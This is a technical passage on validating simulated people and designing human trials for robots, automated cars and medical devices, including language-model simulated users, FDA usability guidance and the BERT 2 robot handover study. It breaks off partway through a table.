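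The test also leaves out what happens next, such as another driver hitting the car from behind after it brakes hard, because estimating that risk would require predicting how the other driver behaves. Waymo has modelled other drivers for a different purpose, to simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken control (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). In these simulations, nearby drivers brake or swerve according to a model that always gives the same response to the same situation.

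More recent research goes beyond response times. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator to study which evasive manoeuvres people choose and how they carry them out. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) models the choice of manoeuvre, its timing and the likelihood of a collision, and tests the model in three very different scenarios. The model is based on a neuroscience theory that treats behaviour as a way of reducing surprise.

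A single response time is particularly misleading when two cars are heading towards each other. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers notice the danger, wait and then respond, depending on how much time they have, how uncertain they are and how much room they have to escape. An automated car that swerved immediately would respond faster than a human driver, but might swerve into the path of an oncoming driver who was about to correct their mistake.

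### Language models as simulated users

Engineers increasingly use language models to simulate the users of systems that people talk or write to, including patients in tests of medical chatbots. Unlike a fixed script, a language model can reply to almost anything the system produces. Researchers have used simulated users widely, but *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies had directly compared them with people in interactive settings.

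*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest such comparisons. It uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent changes flights or handles orders for a customer normally played by a language model. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent, and compared them with 31 language models.

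The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with customers simulated by most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some of the best. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the older models in the study.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
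|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turn such differences into scores by dividing twice the smaller figure by the sum of the two and multiplying by 100, so identical figures score 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. An overall index combines scores for behaviour, task success and ratings of the agent. The best model reached 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

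Some results were much closer to those with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people. With GPT-4o, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success fairly well, although it wrote very differently from a real customer. GPT-5.1 reacted most like people when things went wrong, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by 17.2 points.

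The benchmark's definition of success is also questionable. An interaction passes if the final database matches the expected one, but people considered 70.6% of the interactions that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. So although the figures of 63.6% and 77.8% show that simulated customers make the test easier, neither measures the share of customers who got what they wanted.

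In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from τ-bench. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Testing with simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. These errors partly cancel out in an overall average, which can hide them. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, and they exposed different kinds of failure than people did.

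Similar problems occur in coding and writing tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulated users in these tasks and found that they did not reproduce the range of real users' behaviour. The simulated users lacked some real habits and showed others that real users don't have. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

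Better instructions may not be enough to make a model behave like a real user. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to behave more like the people in their study, some features of its writing improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Newer models have appeared since, but outside the GPT series, models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulated users. The study's participants were also playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

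In robot testing, a language model could generate what the simulated person says. These studies provide no evidence about when a person would reach, pull or walk away, so engineers would have to model those actions from other data.

### How to validate a simulated person

Engineers can treat a simulated person as a prediction of how people behave, and test it on people whose data they did not use to build it. The following procedure uses a robot that hands over cups as its example, but would work equally well for a simulated driver or customer.

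1. State what the simulated person is for. If the team wants to choose between two release speeds, the simulation has to predict which one leads to fewer dropped cups. Set the largest acceptable error before seeing any results.
2. Record people doing the task, then divide them into two groups. All of one person's handovers must go into the same group. Otherwise the model can learn that person's habits and appear to predict them.
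3. Fit the model to the first group only, and don't change it afterwards.
4. Predict the second group's behaviour with the same robot, objects and tasks.
5. Measure how well the first group's results match the second's without any model. A simulated person can't reasonably be expected to do better than this.
6. Compare the spread of behaviour and the types of failure as well as the averages, and do so separately for groups such as older people or wheelchair users.
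7. Change the robot or the room and predict again, because engineers will mostly use the simulation for designs that nobody has tried.

The following invented results show why the sixth step matters. Each of 200 people, and each of 200 simulated people, takes one cup.

| Result | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Took the cup successfully | 160 | 160 |
| Pulled before the robot was ready | 25 | 2 |
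| Never pulled hard enough | 10 | 35 |
| Let go too soon | 5 | 3 |

The success rates are identical, but a team relying on the simulation would make the gripper release more easily. Fixing most of the real failures would require a clearer signal that the robot is ready, and an easier release might cause more dropped cups.

How a robot fails also depends on what the person is doing. *HRIBench* (2026) tested robots with people in three roles. When a person gave instructions, robots often started before the instruction was complete. When a person worked alongside a robot, the robot often acted too early or too late. When a person interrupted, robots frequently carried on with the original plan and came dangerously close to the person. Testing with a simulated person who never interrupts would not reveal this last failure, even if the simulation's other predictions were accurate.

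The second group has to be large enough to reveal a bad prediction. If 16 of 20 people take the cup successfully, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 56% to 94%, so a simulation that predicts 60% and one that predicts 90% would both appear to fit. If 160 of 200 people succeed, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%, which excludes both predictions.

Few teams can recruit 200 people for every new version of a robot. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many versions with simulated users and then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area of use. If people and simulated users rank the versions differently, the team should rely on the people's results and find out which simulated behaviour was wrong.

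## Running trials with people

Engineers can use a user study as test evidence if it checks the same requirements in the same scenarios as the proof or simulation, and if they decide what would count as a failure before the trials begin.

### Choosing scenarios for volunteers

A one-hour session can cover perhaps a dozen scenarios, while a hazard analysis can list hundreds of deviations and a simulation search can find thousands of failures. Volunteers are most useful where the outcome depends on something unknown about people. Engineers can test on a workbench whether a gripper opens when its force sensor fails. But if a robot says "ready" too early, the outcome depends on how soon people pull, whether they let go when nothing happens, and whether they try again.

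Engineers should first repeat simulated failures on the real machine, because some exist only in the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a tool that looks for faults in small drones by fuzzing, which means giving software unusual or badly timed inputs. Researchers tried to repeat six simulated faults in the field, and four occurred. The simulation did not match the real drone in the other two, which involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must respect, and the failsafe, its automatic response to trouble. Six faults are too few to estimate how often simulators produce false failures, but the two mismatches showed which parts of this simulator needed improvement.

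If a scenario passes this check, the team can run it with people in two ways. In a scripted trial, a team member copies the simulated person's movements, as in Bhatt and colleagues' experiment. In a free trial, volunteers do an ordinary task, such as taking a cup and putting it on a table, however they naturally would, and the team counts how often they make the dangerous movement.

### Inserting faults safely

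Rare faults seldom occur during a session, so the team has to cause them. For example, a robot that hands over cups could be programmed to announce "ready" two seconds early, delay the force reading or ignore one pull in five. The simulation should use the same delays so that its results are comparable with those from the session.

The volunteer's safety must not depend on the part that the team is deliberately breaking. A separate controller that the inserted fault cannot affect should limit the arm's speed and force, and someone should stand by with an emergency stop. The team can use cold water in a plastic cup, and can first try each fault on a dummy hand to check that a spill is the worst likely result. These precautions make the trial less realistic, because people may take hold of a cup of cold water less carefully than a cup of hot coffee.

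Volunteers must agree to the risks in advance and be free to stop at any time. The team can tell them that the robot will make mistakes, without saying which ones or when, and explain the faults afterwards. This warning may make volunteers more alert than restaurant customers, so the trial could overstate how quickly people notice a problem.

### The same signals and the same checks

The simulated hand's position is always available in a simulator, but in a laboratory the team has to measure the real hand's position, for example with cameras. The team also has to record it alongside the arm's speed, the gripper's opening, the force at the wrist and the time of each announcement. If the log uses the same names and units as the simulation, the program that checks simulated runs can also check the trial.

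The clocks also have to be synchronized. If the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the robot's, an arm moving at 250 mm/s will appear 2.5 cm from its true position, half the 5 cm limit in Araiza-Illan and colleagues' gripper check.

The checker should return one of four verdicts for each requirement: "passed", "failed", "not exercised" or "not measured". If nobody brushed against the cup, the trial did not exercise the rule about ignoring light touches. If the camera lost sight of the hand, nobody knows how close the gripper came. Counting either case as a pass would make the robot look safer than the evidence shows.

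### Setting the pass mark beforehand

Suppose a robot may release a cup without a firm grasp in at most 1% of handovers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent handovers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A trial with no failures in 300 independent handovers therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. The exact minimum is 299, the figure given earlier for testing an assumption.

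A robot that meets the requirement can easily miss this pass mark. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 handovers without a failure. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The team could allow one failure, but would then need 473 handovers for the same confidence.

The team has to choose between the plans before the trial. If it starts with the first plan, sees one failure and then switches to the second, a robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%. The team should also decide in advance which runs to exclude, such as those where a fire alarm interrupts the volunteer. Otherwise it may be tempted to find a reason to exclude the one run that failed.

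### How many people it takes to find a problem

A trial that looks for design flaws needs fewer people than one that has to demonstrate a low failure rate. If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that it appears at least once among n people is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table gives this probability for several sizes of trial. The BERT 2 handover trial, which the next section describes, had ten volunteers.

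| Share of users affected | 10 people | 15 people | 60 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 79% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 54% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 14% | 45% | 95% |

The formula is accurate only if everyone the problem affects shows it during the session and the researchers notice. If only half of the affected people show it, the team should use half the value of p. For a problem that affects 10% of users, the chance of seeing it among 15 people then falls from 79% to 54%.

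A small trial can still help engineers estimate a rare risk by measuring one part of it. In the invented results in the previous section, 25 of 200 people pulled before the robot was ready. Suppose a machine then makes thousands of early pulls on the robot, and the sensor mistakes one in 200 of them for a firm grasp. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about one wrong release in 1,600 handovers (1/8 × 1/200). To show directly that the rate was no higher than this, the team would need to test about 4,800 volunteers without a wrong release.

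With 25 early pulls among 200 people, the true share of early pulls could be from about 8% to 18%, so the risk could be between one in 2,400 and one in 1,100 even if the sensor's error rate were known exactly. The prediction is also reliable only if the machine pulls the cup as people do. If it always pulls straight up and people twist the cup, the sensor may make more mistakes in use than it did on the workbench.

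### Repeated trials by the same person

It is cheaper to ask 30 people to respond to ten alarms each than to recruit 300 people, but the 300 responses contain less information if each person tends to repeat the same behaviour. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between two trials by the same person. If ρ is 0, another trial by the same person is as informative as a trial by a new one. If ρ is 1, each person always does the same thing, and repeats add nothing. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of independent trials.

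The formula comes from the variance of one person's average result. If each trial has variance σ² and each pair of trials has covariance ρσ², the average of m trials has variance

σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

For independent trials the variance would be σ²/m, so the correlation multiplies it by the design effect.

In the earlier alarm example, 5% of one group of users never noticed an alarm, while the rest noticed each one about 95% of the time. For that group, ρ is about 0.47. The table shows the effective number of independent responses that 300 responses would then provide. The last column is 3 divided by that number, which is a rough upper limit on the rate of missed alarms if nobody in the trial missed one.

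| People × alarms each | Design effect | Effective number of trials | Upper limit if nobody misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 1.0 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 × 5 | 2.9 | 104 | 3% |
| 30 × 10 | 5.3 | 57 | 5% |
| 20 × 15 | 7.6 | 39 | 8% |

Extra repeats soon add little, because 30 people can never provide more information than 30/ρ, or about 63, independent trials, however many alarms they hear. The team also can't estimate ρ from a trial without failures, because all the results are the same. It has to take ρ from an earlier study or give the upper limit for several plausible values. Repeats are still useful for other questions, such as whether people pull sooner after their fifth handover than after their first.

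### Choosing a setting

The right setting depends on which aspects of the situation influence the behaviour in question. The table compares five common choices.

| Setting | Realism | Danger to volunteers | Cost and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory robot | Real machine, weight and contact, but an artificial room | Needs limits on speed and force | Requires a robot, staff and a session for each volunteer |
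| Virtual reality | Almost any scene, but usually no weight or contact | Very low, although a headset can cause nausea | Cheap to repeat exactly once the scene exists |
| Driving simulator | Familiar controls, but no real crash | Very low | Good control, but a realistic simulator is expensive |
| Wizard-of-Oz | Real surroundings and a machine that seems autonomous | Depends on the machine; high near a moving car | Slow, and the operator varies from run to run |
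| Field | The intended place and people | Hardest to control | Expensive, and rare events seldom occur |

Trials with pedestrians and automated vehicles are hard to make both realistic and safe. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Behavior in Interactions with Autonomous Systems*, Li, Mao and colleagues reviewed experiments published between 2014 and 2023. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a disguised driver makes an ordinary car look driverless. The street and the car are real, so for ethical reasons researchers ask pedestrians to indicate when they would cross instead of letting them cross. It remains unclear how well these stated intentions match what people would do.

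Virtual reality lets people walk in front of a car without danger. Some laboratories surround the volunteer with large screens, which are easy to use but expensive and bulky. Headsets are cheaper and can track a person's gaze, but they narrow the field of view and may make people walk unnaturally. Li and colleagues report highly significant differences between behaviour in virtual reality and in the real world, possibly because participants doubt that anything can hurt their virtual bodies. They advise caution in applying results from virtual reality where safety is at stake.

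The follow-up review, *Analyzing the behaviors of pedestrians and cyclists in interactions with autonomous systems* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), covers 99 studies and still recommends virtual reality for situations too dangerous to stage on a street. The two positions are compatible if researchers use virtual reality to find out which situations cause trouble, but not to predict crash rates on real streets. A team could also run one harmless scenario both virtually and physically, with the same people, to measure the difference. If people behaved differently in the two versions, that would be a clear warning about the virtual results, though similar behavior would not prove that people also behave realistically in the dangerous scenarios.

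Waymo's response-time equation, which is based on real crashes and near-crashes, provides an indirect check on driving simulators. Drivers in simulators responded later than the equation predicted in both its most accurate and its least accurate prediction. Simulators may therefore be better at showing which situations slow drivers down than at measuring the delay.

The pedestrian studies also tend to be simple and small. In the conference version of the review, 88% dealt with crossing a road and 89% with a single pedestrian. They typically had 10 to 120 participants and 300 to 2,400 observations, so each person usually contributed many crossings. The most common statistical methods can allow for this repetition, but the machine-learning methods in some of the studies don't, so they fail to account for how few people the data came from.

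### How makers of medical devices test with users

Medical devices have the most developed procedure for this kind of trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its recommendations, which are not legally binding, in FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The central idea is the critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. The maker first looks for such tasks through analysis and small early studies, and removes hazards from the design where possible. It then tests the final design as follows:

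- Recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. Except in rare cases, the company's own employees do not count.
- Give them the training that real users would receive, then wait before the test, because people forget. An hour may be enough, or the test may need to take place days later.
- Include every critical task, and define success for each one beforehand.
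- Let people use the device without help. Researchers should not ask them to think aloud or tell them to read the instructions.
- Record errors and "close calls", in which a user makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time.
- Ask each person afterwards about every error and difficulty, and look for the cause.

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of testing a device that delivers fluid into a patient's vein. Three participants start to flush the tube while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they explain that the options on the screen confused them. Two others make no mistake but find the same screen confusing, and all five suggest improvements. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error.

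The interviews are useful even when the log records what happened. One person may make several errors without noticing, and another may complete every task but describe a control that nearly misled them. In a robot trial, a volunteer who pulled too early might explain that the arm had stopped moving, so the handover seemed ready. The log would show only an early pull, but the explanation would point to a fault in the arm's movement.

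Some dangers are unsuitable for testing by observing users. FDA gives the example of devices that nobody should use in an oxygen-rich environment, where a realistic test would be difficult to run. Makers can instead ask users open questions to find out whether they know about the danger. The answers are evidence of what users know, but not of whether they would remember it in a hurry.

### Why 15 people cannot measure a rare risk

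The minimum of 15 is based on a 2003 study by Faulkner, who collected data from 60 people using one piece of software and examined smaller samples of that group. Samples of five people found 86% of the known problems on average, but one sample found only 55%. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two percentage points.

These percentages cover only known problems. A problem that affects one user in 100 has only a 45% chance of appearing in a group of 60, so many such problems may be missing from the total. The figures also come from a single program. The FDA warns that the usual sample-size formulas wrongly assume that everyone is equally likely to have a given problem, and it describes 15 participants as a practical minimum.

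If all 15 people succeed, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The test is still useful because the maker can fix a problem without knowing how common it is. A single serious error is enough to start an investigation. The FDA describes the test as primarily qualitative and says it is not meant to measure error rates or compare them with a numerical limit.

A robot maker could use the same procedure to find confusing signals and awkward movements. But a trial with 15 people is too small to give a precise error rate for a probabilistic model. That requires a larger trial aimed at one behaviour, such as pulling early.

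Teams that investigate every error must also judge which ones to accept. In one of FDA's examples, participants skip disinfecting a finger before a blood test, although they have read the warning, because "that's just not how I do it". FDA considers the remaining risk acceptable because further redesign would probably not change this habit and the device's benefits outweigh the risk. In another example, someone fails to check an expiry date because they do not expect the test materials to be out of date. FDA allows makers to attribute such an error to the test itself, but warns that many such explanations suggest the test was unrealistic. Robot makers should be especially careful with this excuse. If a volunteer stands too close to a robot arm because they trust the laboratory to keep them safe, a customer in a restaurant may do the same because they trust the restaurant.

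### The rules in force in 2026

FDA's revised *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 edition on 3 August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the changes FDA lists are updated definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a report template. The list does not include a change to the minimum of 15 people per group. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core testing expectations as unchanged.

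A larger change concerns which results makers should send to the regulator. FDA (2026) announced separate guidance on this in May, and it took effect on 1 August. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, explain how to decide. The maker lists each task with its possible errors, the harm they could cause, the measures that reduce the risk and the way it has tested those measures. A submission then falls into one of three categories, depending on what is new and how dangerous a mistake could be:

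- A maker that gives the controller of an implanted drug pump a colour touchscreen should submit a new user test, because the change affects critical tasks on a complex device with a history of user errors.
- The maker of a new single-use blood lancet can explain why it is not submitting a test. The lancet has critical tasks, but it is simple and resembles products that have been on the market for years.
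- A maker that changes only the algorithm in software for detecting lesions, leaving the screen and instructions as they were, can submit a short statement.

The last rule would be risky for an autonomous robot, because a new algorithm can change how people behave even if everything they see and touch stays the same. In one of the FDA's own examples, a user ignores a real overheating warning after repeated false alarms. Robot makers should consider a new trial whenever a software update changes how often the robot makes mistakes or the way it makes them.

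### People as judges of simulated tests

People can also judge the test results, which a program did in the trials described so far. In many simulated tests of self-driving cars, the automatic oracle checks only whether the car stays in its lane. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of tests that pass this check but look unsafe. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid roadside posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it drives through a red light.

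Fifty people watched simulated drives and rated their safety from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe), so that the rule could be compared with human judgement. Participants first watched on an ordinary screen, then wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the car from outside and from the driver's seat. In each view they had a practice drive, followed by one drive on a clear road and one with obstacles. They then repeated this in a second simulator, where they could also control the car's speed with a keyboard. One group experienced a crash.

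Birchler and colleagues found that people's judgements of safety and realism varied with the complexity of the test and with whether they could interact with the car. Judgements of realism also differed by age. People can therefore judge the same lane-keeping result differently. A team that moves from a screen to a headset, or lets participants control the speed, may change their judgements without changing the car's software.

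Participants drove with the keyboard only near the end, after many drives as passengers, so practice or tiredness could account for part of the apparent effect of interaction. Each person also gave about 14 safety ratings. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 700 ratings would provide only about as much information as 140 independent ones.

When people and the rule disagree, either may be wrong. The rule has no information about traffic lights, but a viewer may not know whether the light turned red before or after the car reached it. Birchler and colleagues could not tell in their own example. They also note that the simulated speed bumps have sharp edges that damage the car even at reasonable speeds, so the problem may be in the simulated road.

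Human judges are most useful for finding rules that the automatic checks lack. The team can ask several people to judge each run without telling them the automatic verdict, and to explain every low rating. If many mention a red light, engineers can add a check for red lights and apply it to thousands of runs. Complaints that the car "felt nervous" are harder to turn into a formula, so people will have to keep judging that quality in each new version. Their ratings should not overrule a measured collision, however safe the drive seemed.

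### Who takes part

Results from a trial apply only to people like the participants, and robotics researchers have mostly recruited from a narrow group. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, describing the societies that supply most participants in psychology experiments.

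Only 68 of the studies gave the number of participants of each nationality. In these, 79% of the 9,977 participants came from Western countries, and 64% came from the United States alone. Of the 270 studies that clearly reported education, 239 included highly educated people. The average age was 24 or below in about a third of the studies that reported it. Men and women took part in similar numbers. Because so many studies left out these details, the percentages may not hold for the whole field. The missing details also mean that an engineer who wants to reuse a measured reaction time often cannot find out what kind of people it was measured in.

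Disability matters even more for a robot that hands things to people. Seaborn and colleagues found that only 150 of the 827 studies mentioned participants' disability status, and 69 of those gave no details. Eighteen studies described their participants as healthy, able-bodied or typically developing, although 12 of these were about developing technology for disabled people. Only 17 studies reported participants' height and 19 their handedness, both of which affect how someone reaches for a cup.

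If a study recruits from a group that differs from the robot's users, a larger sample does not correct the bias. Suppose 5% of a restaurant's customers cannot grip a cup firmly enough for the robot to release it. A random sample of 60 customers has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but a sample of healthy engineering students may have almost no chance, even with 600 students. The team should recruit people with a weak grip as a separate group, as the FDA recommends for distinct groups of medical device users, and report their results separately.

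### Instructions and novelty

A trial cannot test an assumption about people if the instructions tell volunteers to behave as assumed. If a researcher says "Wait until the robot says 'ready', then pull firmly upwards", the trial cannot show whether people would wait or pull upwards without being told. The volunteers may do both perfectly, which will make a proof that relies on these assumptions seem well supported, but restaurant customers will not have these instructions. It would be better to tell volunteers only "The robot will bring you a drink".

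Researchers can also influence people without meaning to. Volunteers may guess what a study is for and try to help, especially if the person asking the questions also built the robot. Someone from outside the team can run the sessions, and the people who analyse the recordings should not know which version of the robot they are watching.

Most volunteers have never used the robot, so they may move slowly, watch the arm closely and forgive its mistakes because they find it interesting. A few practice handovers reduce this effect, but they are appropriate only if people will use the robot repeatedly. The FDA similarly says that people should use an emergency defibrillator only once in a test, because a bystander gets no second attempt, while users of a device that takes practice can have several. For a robot waiter, each volunteer's first handover is the best evidence of how new customers will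 behave. A kitchen assistant who works beside the robot all day needs a longer trial, and even several sessions may not show how that person will behave after months of use.

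## Comparing proofs, simulations and trials: a robot handover

Once engineers have a proof, a set of simulations and a trial for the same requirement, they can compare the results. Webster and colleagues did this with BERT 2, the humanoid robot from earlier sections. *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* first described the work in 2016, and a journal version followed in 2020. Their method, corroborative verification and validation, requires engineers to explain every disagreement between the results and to revise the models or the requirement where necessary.

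### The task and the targets

BERT 2 and a person are building a table, and the robot hands the person a table leg. The handover follows the protocol that Araiza-Illan and colleagues tested in simulation, with the same three checks before the robot lets go:

- **Gaze:** Motion-tracking cameras follow the position and direction of the person's head, which gives a rough indication of whether they are looking at the leg.
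- **Pressure:** The robot senses small changes in the position of its fingers, which indicate whether the person is taking the weight.
- **Location:** The motion-tracking system measures whether the person's hand is on the leg.

The person must meet all three conditions within a time limit. Based on estimates of acceptable productivity, Webster and colleagues set the target success rate for handovers at 95% in a factory and 60% in a research laboratory. Users might also care about other things, such as whether the robot communicates. *BiB* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), from the same research project, compared an expressive robot with one that was faster and made fewer errors but did not communicate.

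Webster and colleagues compared success rates because a percentage can show differences between models that a yes-or-no result would miss. They limited the comparison to a "typical use case", in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed.

### From almost 100% to 80%

The model checker PRISM calculated the first result, a success rate of 99.9995%. In the model, the person always looked, pulled and held the leg correctly. Webster and colleagues had no data on the sensors, so they assumed that each reading was right 95% of the time.

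The rate was so high because the modelled robot kept taking readings until all three were right or 100 seconds had passed. The chance that all three readings in a set are right is 0.95³, or about 0.857. If the sets are independent, the chance of six wrong sets in a row is 0.143⁶, or about eight in a million. A sensor that missed the person's pull would almost certainly detect it moments later.

Next, the team ran the robot's control code in simulation. In early runs, the robot sometimes dropped the leg while picking it up or carrying it, which could not happen in the PRISM model. The program that checked the simulation would also have missed these drops, because it started only when all three sensor readings were right, and then tested whether the robot let go. If the robot dropped the leg before that, the check never started and could not report a failure. Webster and colleagues rewrote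 the check to start when the robot grasped the leg. In the next 100 simulations, 80 handovers succeeded and the robot dropped the leg in the other 20.

Before recruiting volunteers, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times with nobody receiving it. The robot dropped it three times. Dropping the object was therefore a real fault, which the formal model had left out and the simulator had greatly exaggerated.

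### Ten volunteers

Ten adults then took part in the trial. Each received clear instructions and practised until they had completed three successful handovers in a row. Each person's next ten handovers counted towards the results.

| Volunteer | Robotics experience | Practice runs | Successes out of 10 | Causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entrepreneur | 5 | 9 | Pressure |
| 2 | Postdoctoral | 4 | 10 | |
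| 3 | Postgraduate | 6 | 8 | Pressure, location |
| 4 | None | 6 | 7 | Grip, pressure (twice) |
| 5 | None | 6 | 9 | Grip |
| 6 | Postdoctoral | 3 | 10 | |
| 7 | Postgraduate | 3 | 10 | |
| 8 | Postdoctoral | 6 | 6 | Pressure (twice), location (twice) |
| 9 | Postdoctoral | 3 | 9 | Pressure |
| 10 | Postgraduate | 6 | 10 | |

Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded. Webster and colleagues used videos and sensor logs to find the cause of each failure. The robot dropped the leg twice. In seven handovers it failed to detect the volunteer's pull, each time because the person had pulled more gently than usual. In the other three, the tracking system briefly lost the leg and recorded it in the wrong place, so the volunteer's hand did not appear to be on it.

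The practice runs suggest that beginners would do worse. Seven of the ten volunteers needed more than three runs, so each of them must have had at least one failure in the first three. At most 23 of the first 30 handovers therefore succeeded, or 77%. If the success rate in practice had been 88%, we would expect only about three people to need extra runs, and the chance of seven or more needing them would have been about 1.5%. The published success rate excludes the practice runs, so it describes people who have already learned what the robot needs.

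Webster and colleagues found no significant effect of robotics experience, and no significant change in human-related failures over the ten counted handovers. The trial included only two complete beginners, so it could easily have missed a difference.

### Tuning the simulator

The team then adjusted the simulator to match the failures in the trial. They gave the simulated leg and robot more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and made the tracking system lose the leg at random. To reproduce the missed pulls, they lowered the simulated person's minimum pulling force from 5 newtons to 1. They found this value by trial and error because the recordings did not show how hard the volunteers had pulled.

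After tuning, 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded. The table compares the number of failures with the number expected at the rates measured in the trial.

| Cause of failure | Expected from the trial | Tuned simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drops the leg | 10 | 8 |
| Robot misses the pull | 35 | 32 |
| Tracking system loses the leg | 15 | 21 |
| Control program crashes | 0 | 1 |

The success rates match more closely than the causes of failure because some of the differences cancel out. One difference may come from a mismatch in units. The tracking fault occurred in 3.1% of the volunteers' handovers, but the team programmed it to occur in 3.1% of the simulated readings.

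### Correcting the formal model

Webster and colleagues revised the PRISM model in four steps:

1. They replaced the assumed sensor error rates with those from the trial: 7.1% for missed pulls, 3.1% for location errors and zero for gaze. The calculated success rate was still 99.9995%.
2. They gave each sensor only one result per handover. The rate fell to 90.0%.
3. They added a 2% chance of dropping the leg, which reduced it to 88.2%.
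4. They added a 0.2% chance of the software crash seen in simulation, which reduced it to 88.0%.

The second step made by far the largest difference. The robot missed the pull in 7.1% of handovers, but the first model applied that rate separately to each reading. Someone who pulls too gently will probably still be pulling too gently a tenth of a second later, so more readings do not help much. Treating these misses as independent is the same mistake as in the alarm example.

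With one result per sensor, PRISM's answer is simply the chance that none of the four faults occurs:

0.998 × 0.98 × 0.929 × 0.969 = 0.880.

The factors are the chances of avoiding a crash, a dropped leg, a missed pull and a location error.

### How much the agreement proves

The final figures were 88.0% from the formal model, 87.8% from simulation and 88.0% from the trial. Webster and colleagues summarise them as 87.9% ± 0.1% and argue that the agreement increases confidence in the experimental result.

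This agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four factors in the formal model came from the volunteers, and the crash rate came from the simulator the team had tuned to match them. If the volunteers had succeeded in only 70 handovers, the same procedure would have produced a model with a success rate of about 70%. The ±0.1% measures only the spread of the three results. Random variation alone gives the 500 simulations a margin of error of about three percentage points.

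Webster and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They say that the match in success rates slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy, and that the trial alone would have given a similar figure. They also warn that failure rates measured under one set of conditions may not hold under others.

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "corroborate". In everyday use, two results corroborate each other if they are consistent, the sense used in the BERT 2 study. For the philosopher Karl Popper, a claim gains corroboration when it survives a serious attempt to prove it false. Schwammberger and colleagues, who include some of the BERT 2 researchers, propose working towards this stricter standard by testing at the limits of a proof's assumptions. For BERT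 2, this could mean testing the handover with people who pull very gently or look away just before the robot lets go.

Engineers can still use the revised model to compare repairs. If the robot detected every gentle pull, the product would rise to 0.948, just short of the factory's 95% target. Preventing only the drops and crashes would raise it to 0.900. Engineers would therefore have to fix the missed pulls and at least one other fault to reach the target. However, a more sensitive pressure check might make the robot let go when someone brushes against the leg, and the trial provides no data on that risk.

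### Faults that the comparison exposed

Webster and colleagues also tested seven other requirements, without trying to bring the results into agreement.

| Requirement | Trial | Tuned simulation | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Keep hold if the person is not ready | Never exercised | 53 of 53 passed | 100% |
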